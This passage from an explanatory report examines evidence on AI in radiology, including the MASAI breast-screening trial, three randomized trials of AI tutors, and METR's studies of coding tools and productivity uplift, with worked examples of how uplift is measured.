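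These figures rule out mass replacement so far, but they do not show that AI created the extra demand, since an ageing population needs more scans anyway.

### Why better reading did not replace radiologists

Most products do one task on one type of image, such as detecting a broken rib on a chest CT. To replace a radiologist, a hospital would need dozens of these products, plus someone to decide which to use for each patient. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of US scans. Developers neglect many other uses partly because they have too few labelled images to train on.

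Licensing keeps a doctor involved even where a product works well. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works alone than for software that assists a physician. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is one of the few products to meet the higher standard. Clinics may use it only on adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Developers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so products on sale tend to lag behind the best available models.

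Malpractice insurers are also cautious, because a software fault can harm many patients before anyone notices, while a radiologist's error usually harms one. Their policies therefore often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. A hospital that let software sign reports would carry the risk itself, unless the vendor accepted it. The maker of IDx-DR accepts that risk for clinics that follow the conditions on its label.

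Payment rules weaken the financial case for replacing radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that removed the radiologist would save a salary but lose the fee. If it uses an assistive tool instead, it keeps the radiologist and the fee, and the tool has to pay for itself by helping each radiologist do more or better work.

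Radiologists also spend much of their time on work other than reading images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and reviewing requests. If AI halved the reading time and changed nothing else, the same work would take 82% of the original time, so each radiologist could handle about 1.22 times as many patients. If AI did all of the reading, each could handle about 1.56 times as many (1 ÷ 0.64). This limit is higher for some radiologists today because, as a reader of Mousa's article objected, many now work remotely and do little except read.

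### More scans when reading gets faster

If each radiologist at a hospital handles 1.56 times as many patients and the number of patients also grows 1.56 times, the hospital needs the same number of radiologists. Economists call demand elastic when a fall in price causes a proportionally larger rise in the quantity people buy. For scans, a shorter wait for results acts like a lower price.

Radiology had already been through a technological change in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. After departments went digital, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors order more scans when the results arrive in time to be useful, and US imaging per insured patient rose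 by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

A 60% increase in scans would more than absorb a 27% gain in productivity, but not a 98% gain. Elastic demand therefore protects jobs only while the number of scans grows at least as fast as productivity. The digital case is also imperfect evidence, because scanners became faster in the same years, which probably caused some of the growth in scans.

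Hinton now expects demand for health care to keep up with gains in efficiency. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that if doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much health care. Someone would still have to pay for that care and provide it, and reading scans faster does not relieve a shortage of the radiologic technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of these technologists, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

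### The MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, by contrast, AI removed much of the reading work, and the results were at least as good. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could identify the women whose mammograms needed only one reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they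 examined the images before switching on the software's marks for suspicious findings. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this number after two years of follow-up.

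| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
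| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. This follows almost directly from the design, in which nine-tenths of women got one reading and the rest got two, an average of 1.1 per woman instead of 2. The researchers could not know in advance whether radiologists would miss more cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers at screening (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and false alarms barely changed.

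The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was their aim, but they did not show a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

Sensitivity in the AI group, 338 ÷ (338 + 82), rose mainly because screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and treating those women would have been unnecessary. The findings of Hernström and colleagues partly ease this concern, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and detection of the least aggressive early form did not increase.

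The trial has other limits. Radiologists knew which group they were reading, and the researchers tested one AI product with one manufacturer's mammography machines. The researchers counted readings but did not measure working time. According to MedImaging, they estimated that the 36,886 readings avoided among the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist about 4.6 months at 50 mammograms an hour.

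Several of the usual barriers were absent. Mammography screening is a common, standardised examination used mainly to answer one question. A radiologist still read every image, so software did not have to sign reports. Sweden also invites women on a fixed schedule, so faster reading did not lead to more scans. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method and that in principle they need only connect the software to their existing computer systems.

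Results from routine screening are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after a Danish programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and the reading workload fell by 33.5%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of these gains.

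The saving in labour is harder to reproduce where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to remove. In Korea's national programme, which uses single reading, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

### General models and the verdict on the forecast

Newer models weaken the first of these barriers, the narrowness of products. Developers train general models, often called foundation models, on large, varied datasets and then apply them to many tasks. Alibaba's general medical-imaging model appeared in *Science* in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) for the same month included chest X-ray software built on a foundation model.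 Another product with FDA clearance checks a single CT scan for 14 urgent conditions, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). A hospital could cover more of its work with fewer such products, though it would still need to check how well each one detects each condition in its own patients.

European regulators have also begun to allow software to report some cases without a human reader. Blake reports that in September 2026 the company Vara obtained certification for software that can report normal breast screenings in 32 countries without a radiologist's review. This goes further than MASAI, but screening programmes still have to decide whether to use the software. In the United States, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments in August on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

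Some hospital leaders think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. The AuntMinnie opinion article that quotes him argues that AI is not ready to do this at any meaningful scale. Wu argues that doctors cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Hospitals that want doctors to catch those mistakes will have to keep training people to read scans.

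Gans finds it reassuring for other workers that radiology has survived, because the job looked so exposed to AI. That inference is weaker for occupations without radiology's licensing and payment rules.

Hinton's forecast about image reading was too early. AI beat radiologists on particular tests within his deadline, and the MASAI trial supports the direction he predicted. But ten years after the forecast, AI does not read most scans on its own, and his revised forecast has no date, so nobody can yet say how early he was.

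He was wrong about training, and later progress cannot change that. US radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so those who started in 2016 qualified around 2021 and have worked through a shortage ever since. If training programmes had followed his advice, hospitals would have had almost no newly qualified radiologists for the past five years.

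## AI tutors: three trials with three results

Licensing, insurance and payment rules keep doctors involved in reading scans, but a school needs little more than devices and accounts to adopt an AI tutor, a chatbot that explains material and asks students questions. Students may still ignore the tutor, use it without learning much, or learn things that their grades do not reflect.

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 had very different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that classes in Sierra Leone that used the company's Gemini chatbot gained 0.26 standard deviations in maths over eight weeks. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports gains of about 0.06 standard deviations a year in Tennessee, where students seldom talked to the tutor. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports that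 access to a tutor at the University of Maryland lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 aged 13 or older, in 48 classes at 12 schools | Students behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Product | Gemini's Guided Learning mode | Khan Academy exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | University study assistant built on GPT-4o |
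| Assigned by lottery | Classes | Year groups within schools | Instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | 96% tried the tutor, but most used it rarely | About 15% ever used it |
| Outcome | Maths test by an outside firm | District's standard maths test | Final course grades |
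| Effect of access (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 per school year | −0.37 within the same course, −0.29 in all courses |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval 0.03 to 0.49 | 95% interval roughly −0.01 to 0.13 | All-course figure significant only at the 10% level |

The Tennessee gain was larger in the second year, at 0.08, and statistically significant. The Maryland result is less certain than it looks from the figure of 0.37, because the drop across all courses was smaller and could plausibly be due to chance. The abstract of an October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure for grades.

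### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

The effects in the table are effects of offering a tutor, averaged over students who used it and students who never opened it.

Suppose a tutor raises the scores of students who use it by 0.3 standard deviations, but only 10% of the students with access use it. If access does nothing for the rest, the average effect of offering the tutor is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations. A trial would need about 100 times as many students to detect an effect of 0.03 as to detect one of 0.3. A school that buys the tutor should expect an average gain of 0.03 unless it can get more students to use it. A student who plans to use it regularly can hope for a gain closer to 0.3 if she resembles the students who used it in the trial.

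Researchers can also reverse this calculation by dividing the effect of the offer by the share of students who used the tool. This works only if the offer has no effect on students who don't use the tool and if users can be clearly distinguished from non-users.

Students in Sierra Leone used the tutor for different amounts of time. Google estimates that completing the intended 12 hours raised scores by 0.38. That is close to 0.258 ÷ 0.69, a calculation that attributes the whole gain to students who reached 12 hours and none to a student who did 11. Google also estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour, or about 0.19 for 12 hours. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a school planning 12 hours of lessons, since some classes did more than twice that.

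In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan prefers the estimated effect on participants in Tennessee, a gain of 0.14 from a full year in the programme. Students left remedial maths once their scores improved, and about 40% of the sample had left by the final term. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because excluding them would have removed the students the programme had helped most. The estimate of 0.14 corrects for their departure, and is too high if they kept some of what they had learned. It also covers the whole programme of exercises and tutor, so it does not measure the effect of talking to the AI alone.

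If the Maryland assistant affected only the 15% of students who used it, an average drop of 0.29 standard deviations would mean that each user lost about 1.9, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. That is implausible, especially since about 40% of those users had only one session. The education professor Bartanen (2026) concludes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that if the effect is real, most of it must have reached students in some way other than through their use of the assistant.

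### From access to use

Typically, only around one student in twenty uses learning software in the way its makers recommend, even if it helps those who do. Education researchers call this the "five-percent problem" (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Google's researchers expected something similar in Sierra Leone, but students averaged about 15 hours of use, a quarter more than requested.

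The main reason is probably that teachers there decided when the class would use Gemini, and they used it in half of their maths lessons. In each lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, then pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, one typing and the other taking notes. The class then discussed what it had learned. Each school also had a staff member who charged the devices and fixed faults, which many schools would not have outside a trial.

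In Tennessee, the tutor was part of a compulsory daily session of 25 to 40 minutes. The sessions got students to practise for about 30 minutes a week on average, but students could do the exercises without messaging Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to their exercises. The median student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

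Few messages resembled a conversation with a tutor. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 9% were off-task, such as requests for jokes. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students may have given bare answers because Khanmigo kept asking questions, but they rarely asked any of their own. When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but most students do not use it that way.

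Maryland's assistant was optional. Bartanen notes that there was almost no use in most courses, and that one or two science and technology courses accounted for much of the total.

Teachers can raise use without building whole lessons around the AI. Barshay describes an Arizona programme in which teachers assigned problems on a website with an AI tutor called Goblins. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, though only 6% used the site for half an hour a week. The students who did more problems scored 0.11 standard deviations higher, but they may have been more motivated.

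More use does not guarantee more learning, however. *Access is Not Enough* describes two trials of an AI reading programme in which nearly half of the children working alone never used it, even though time was set aside for it. Encouragement from an adult increased use but, according to Oreopoulos and Low, did not raise achievement.

### From use to learning

In Tennessee, the gains seem to come from practice on the exercises. Students gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor found about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used the platform most efficiently. Among students with access, those who mastered more skills improved more, but the number of chats made no difference once the researchers controlled for skills mastered.

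This evidence is indirect, because the trial did not include a group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. In 14 of the 18 schools, comparison classes also used other maths software at least some of the time. The same researchers did randomize access to an AI tutor in the same district, in an experiment that lasted one class. The tutor made students more accurate on the next question, but its estimated effect on a test a week later was small and imprecise.

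Even a small gain can be good value. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per student per year because the remedial sessions already had staff. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year but costs several thousand dollars per student.

Google's trial also tested a package, which combined Gemini with structured pair work. It compared these lessons with ordinary ones, so it does not show how much students would have gained from equally structured pair work without AI. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so training does not explain the difference. Google describes the teachers' contribution as no less essential than the AI's.

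The quality of ordinary schooling may matter too. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an AI lesson may have replaced weaker teaching than it would have elsewhere. Google equates the gain of 0.26 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That implies students in these countries typically progress by only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, which is part of why the gain looks so large in years.

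The Sierra Leone and Tennessee results differ less per hour of use than in total. Students in Sierra Leone gained about 0.016 standard deviations per hour, roughly twice the Tennessee figure. They also spent 15 hours on the programme in eight weeks, compared with 5.7 hours in the first year and 10.8 in the second for Tennessee students. Novelty may have helped in the shorter Sierra Leone trial, since teachers said that students rushed to class for the Gemini lessons. Google has not shown whether the gains lasted.

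Students who hand their work to an AI can also learn less. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that could only guide students avoided this harm. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a randomized comparison of 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs. Those with early access to AI help scored 2.6 points higher on homework, but their adjusted scores on an exam without AI were 2.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from 5.6 lower to 0.7 higher.

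The products in the three trials differed in how readily they gave answers. Gemini's Guided Learning mode mostly responded with leading questions, and only about 2% of its messages gave a solution outright. Khanmigo also withholds answers, but that alone did not get Tennessee students to use it. The Maryland assistant answered directly unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the semester. About 74% of student requests to it were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. But most Maryland students never used the assistant, so students handing their work to it cannot explain much of the fall in grades.

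### From learning to grades

Both school trials measured learning with standardised tests. The Maryland trial used final grades, which instructors set and often base on more than exams. Access to the assistant reduced participation in online course activities, including discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations. Where those activities counted towards the grade, a student who participated less could have learned just as much and still received a lower grade.

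Chance is another possible explanation. The lottery assigned 15 instructors to add the assistant and 15 to teach without it. Several strict graders could have landed in the same group, and having 2,379 students does little to offset that. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects but not between instructors.

An official assistant may also have affected students who never opened it. Some may have taken it as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework, and some instructors may have changed how they taught. Liu and colleagues say readers should interpret their results in light of wider AI use at the university. The assistant's logs don't record what students did with other chatbots.

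A larger trial at universities had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers measured learning mainly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. The Maryland trial differed on both points, so comparing the two does not show whether tool design or the choice of outcome matters more.

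### What the trials imply elsewhere

Each of the three trials used a different product, age group and outcome, so they cannot show whether teachers, tutor design or ordinary schooling caused the results to differ. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same tutor to supervised and unsupervised classes and add a group with the same lessons but no AI.

The trials show why a school should not predict its own results from an average across experiments. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the average effect across 14 other experiments at 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.29. If 0.19 were the effect on every student who uses a tutor, the average effect of offering one would be only 0.03 at Maryland's rate of use. A better model would raise that figure only if users learned more from it or more students used it.

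The estimated effects also varied between students in two of the three trials. In Sierra Leone, the estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Google suspects that lower motivation and poorer reading and computer skills held the weaker students back. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups in Tennessee, but all of their students were already behind in maths, and the trial could have missed moderate differences. In Maryland, the estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college, the group that universities often hope free tutoring will help.

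## Coding tools: faster work and more valuable work

So many programmers now refuse to work without AI that it is hard for researchers to measure how AI affects their work, whereas most students in Tennessee and Maryland barely used the AI tutors they were offered. Programming is also the work for which evaluators have measured AI's capability most closely, so it is a good field in which to compare what models can do in tests with what their users gain.

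### What the time horizon measures

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons had reached up to 27 hours and were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of longer tasks, which METR needed because its older set, as it had warned, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

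To estimate a horizon, METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which its predicted chance of success was 50%. But its results varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who has learned which tasks suit a model can do the others herself, and so get more from it than a 50% success rate suggests.

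METR mostly takes task lengths from people who finished the task. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for failed attempts would raise METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%.

AI companies have improved their models on tasks like METR's through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can check an answer quickly. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

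METR has also begun to test this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so these results may soon be out of date.

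METR found a similar gap within programming. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Code can pass every test and still be hard for colleagues to understand or change.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to calculate how much time developers save. METR explains that this calculation also requires data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to write a program that would take a developer four hours. If she then needs three hours to check and repair it, she saves only 50 minutes.

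### Two experiments with developers

METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 to measure the saving directly. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks that they meant to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, so the same developers worked both with and without it.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had saved them around a fifth of their time. According to METR, they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

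The slowdown finding is now out of date, and METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had during the trial. The trial is still useful evidence that experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up.

In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives separate results for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and the 47 who were new.

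| Start of experiment | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI. Both of the later intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. The change from +19% to −18% is less dramatic than it looks, because the second figure comes from only ten of the original sixteen developers.

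### How adoption spoiled the comparison

METR considers the later data unreliable, mainly because a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The experiment therefore lost many of the people who expected the most from AI. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

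Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each, so it saves 3 hours out of 10, or 30%. If she keeps three of those four out of the experiment, seven tasks remain, and AI saves 45 minutes out of 7 hours, or about 11%. The experiment then misses most of the effect, even though random assignment treats the remaining tasks fairly.

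Pay was lower than the $150 an hour METR had offered in the first trial, which probably added to the problem. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long either job took. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so comparing only completion times could miss differences in the work itself.

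METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, because the missing people and tasks were the ones developers expected AI to help most. It is reasonable to infer that the estimates are too low, but the data do not show by how much.

Better tools will make clean experiments harder to run, since developers give up more by working without them. These experiments are easiest while few people depend on a tool, which is usually when the tool is weakest. The most trustworthy estimates will therefore tend to be for tools that people no longer use.

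Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people withholding particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part. METR has since tried giving everyone AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

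Participants in the pilot did not have to work without AI and could not withhold tasks. The drawback is that the result does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Everyone also did the same task, which had an easily measured outcome, so the factor of 1.8 may not apply to ordinary work.

### What workers report

Surveys also don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked them separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

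Respondents answered three questions about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answered "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but many people's answers did not match in this way. They were probably giving rough impressions of a quantity they had never calculated.

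Respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent thought AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. METR's first trial was under way at that time, and its developers were working more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work, and extra value is not the same as saved time, but the contrast suggests that respondents remembered the tools as more useful than they were.

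METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have given it too much weight. METR also examined seven people who reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more and could not judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, though METR suspected that the work's value had grown less than its volume.

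The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. This is consistent with a large benefit, but METR treats it as weak evidence because METR had to rely on an AI model's estimates of people's salaries, and because employers receive most of the value of an employee's extra output.

These weaknesses make both the 3x figure for speed and the 1.4x to 2x figure for value uncertain. But it is unsurprising that people report larger gains in speed than in value, and the difference would probably remain if everyone answered accurately.

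### Three measures of uplift

AI speeds up some tasks more than others, and people respond by doing more of the tasks it speeds up. A single factor for "how much faster AI makes you" therefore depends on which tasks it covers. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, compare three measures for a worker with a fixed number of hours:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time her pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same tasks would take with it.
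- Uplift on new tasks is the time the tasks she now chooses would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of what she produces with AI, divided by the value of what she produced without it.

They prove that, under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Value rises at least as much as the first measure. Suppose uplift on old tasks is 1.5. The worker could keep her old mix of tasks and do 1.5 times as much of each in the same hours. If that extra output makes her work worth 1.5 times as much, she can get that gain with her old mix, and she will change the mix only if another is worth more.

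The upper limit follows from her choice of tasks before AI. Suppose uplift on her new tasks is 3. Without AI, those tasks would have taken three times the hours she had, so she could have done only a third of each, for a third of the value. She chose her old tasks instead, so they must have been worth at least that much. Her new work can therefore be worth at most three times her old work.

This argument holds only if doing n times as much of every task produces n times the value, and if the worker chooses the most valuable mix of tasks. Choosing that mix requires her to know how long each task takes with and without AI.

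Economists use the same reasoning to measure the cost of living. When some prices fall, the amount shoppers would save by buying the same things as last year understates how much better off they are, because they can also switch to things that have become cheaper. The amount they save on this year's shopping, compared with buying it at last year's prices, overstates the benefit, because they would not have bought some of those things at the old prices.

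### Ten hours on two tasks

Suppose a developer works ten hours, eight on task A (for example, deciding what a program should do) and two on task B (writing the code). A unit of either task takes an hour. AI then makes B five times faster, so a unit of B takes 12 minutes, while a unit of A still takes an hour.

Suppose the value of her work is A^0.8 × B^0.2, where A and B are the units she completes. She then gets the most value by spending 80% of her time on A and 20% on B, however fast she does each. So she still spends eight hours on A and two on B, but now completes ten units of B instead of two.

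Her old tasks, eight units of A and two of B, took 10 hours without AI. With AI they would take 8 + 2 × 0.2 = 8.4 hours. Uplift on old tasks is 10 ÷ 8.4 = 1.19.

Her new tasks, eight units of A and ten of B, take 10 hours with AI and would take 18 without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8.

For value, A is unchanged and B is five times as large, so uplift in value is 5^0.2 = 1.38.

The 1.19 figure understates the value of her work because it leaves out the eight extra units of B. The 1.8 figure is too high because it counts each extra unit as a full hour of work, although she did not think those units were worth an hour each when they took that long. If a survey asked how long her current work would have taken by hand, she could honestly report an 80% speed-up while producing 38% more value.

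The result also depends on how well extra units of B can substitute for A. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of B to A rises when B becomes 1% cheaper relative to A. The formula above has an elasticity of 1. Other values give different results from the same starting point and the same fivefold speed-up:

| Elasticity of substitution | Hours spent on B with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
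|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.19 | 1.80 | 3.22 |

With weaker substitution, extra code is less useful without extra planning, so the developer moves some of her time from coding (B) to planning (A). In the extreme case, every unit of code needs four units of planning, and all three measures are the same. Planning then limits her output, so even if AI wrote the code instantly, she could only go from eight units of planning to ten and produce 1.25 times as much.

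The gap between the measures grows as AI gets faster. If AI made B 100 times faster and the elasticity were 1, uplift on new tasks would be 20.8, but value would increase only by a factor of 2.5.

### Cheap tasks and disputed assumptions

METR calls work "Cadillac tasks" when people do it only because AI has made it quick, and when it adds much less value than you would expect from the time it once would have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began using an AI agent to build personal apps that would each once have taken him months. He had built almost none before, which suggests that he had never thought them worth much time. They think such tasks may partly explain why workers say AI makes them two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows modestly.

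According to Windfall Trust's *Mismeasuring productivity and agents*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions about utility functions, the formulas that turn completed tasks into value. They acknowledged simplifying, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

In the developer example, whether the inequality holds depends on the formula for value. If extra output has diminishing returns, so that the value of her work is the square root of A^0.8 × B^0.2, her best plan stays the same, but value increases only by a factor of 1.17, the square root of 1.38. That is less than the uplift on old tasks, so the inequality fails.

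The result also holds if value is measured by the time she would have needed without AI to produce work of the same value. That is still 13.8 hours instead of 10, because taking a square root does not change which results are equally valuable. Cunningham and Whitfill also define uplift in value this way, and they derive a similar inequality for a different family of formulas, using differences in value instead of ratios. Their reply therefore seems right about the general conclusion, but anyone who wants a number for a real job has to justify a formula for that job.

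METR's first trial makes it harder to defend the assumption that workers know how much AI speeds up each task. METR accepts that mistaken beliefs could reverse the order of the measures. If a developer moves her time to tasks where AI only seems to speed her up, her uplift may be lower on the new tasks than on the old ones. She may also spend time on tasks where AI helps little today in order to learn how to use it.

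Estimates from chatbot logs have a similar problem. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that using Anthropic's chatbot Claude raises overall productivity by about 17%, based on calculations that people regularly used it for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time those tasks took by 80%. METR thinks the result is probably too high, because people bring Claude the jobs it does best. Even if Claude translates a paragraph five times faster than a translator, it may not speed up everything in the official category of translation work.

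### From written code to released software

For most companies, new code has no value until someone has reviewed, tested and released it. Suppose a change takes ten days to reach customers: three to write, two to review and five to test and release. If AI makes the writing five times faster, the total falls to 7.6 days. If developers then submit so many more changes that review takes twice as long, the total rises to 9.6 days.

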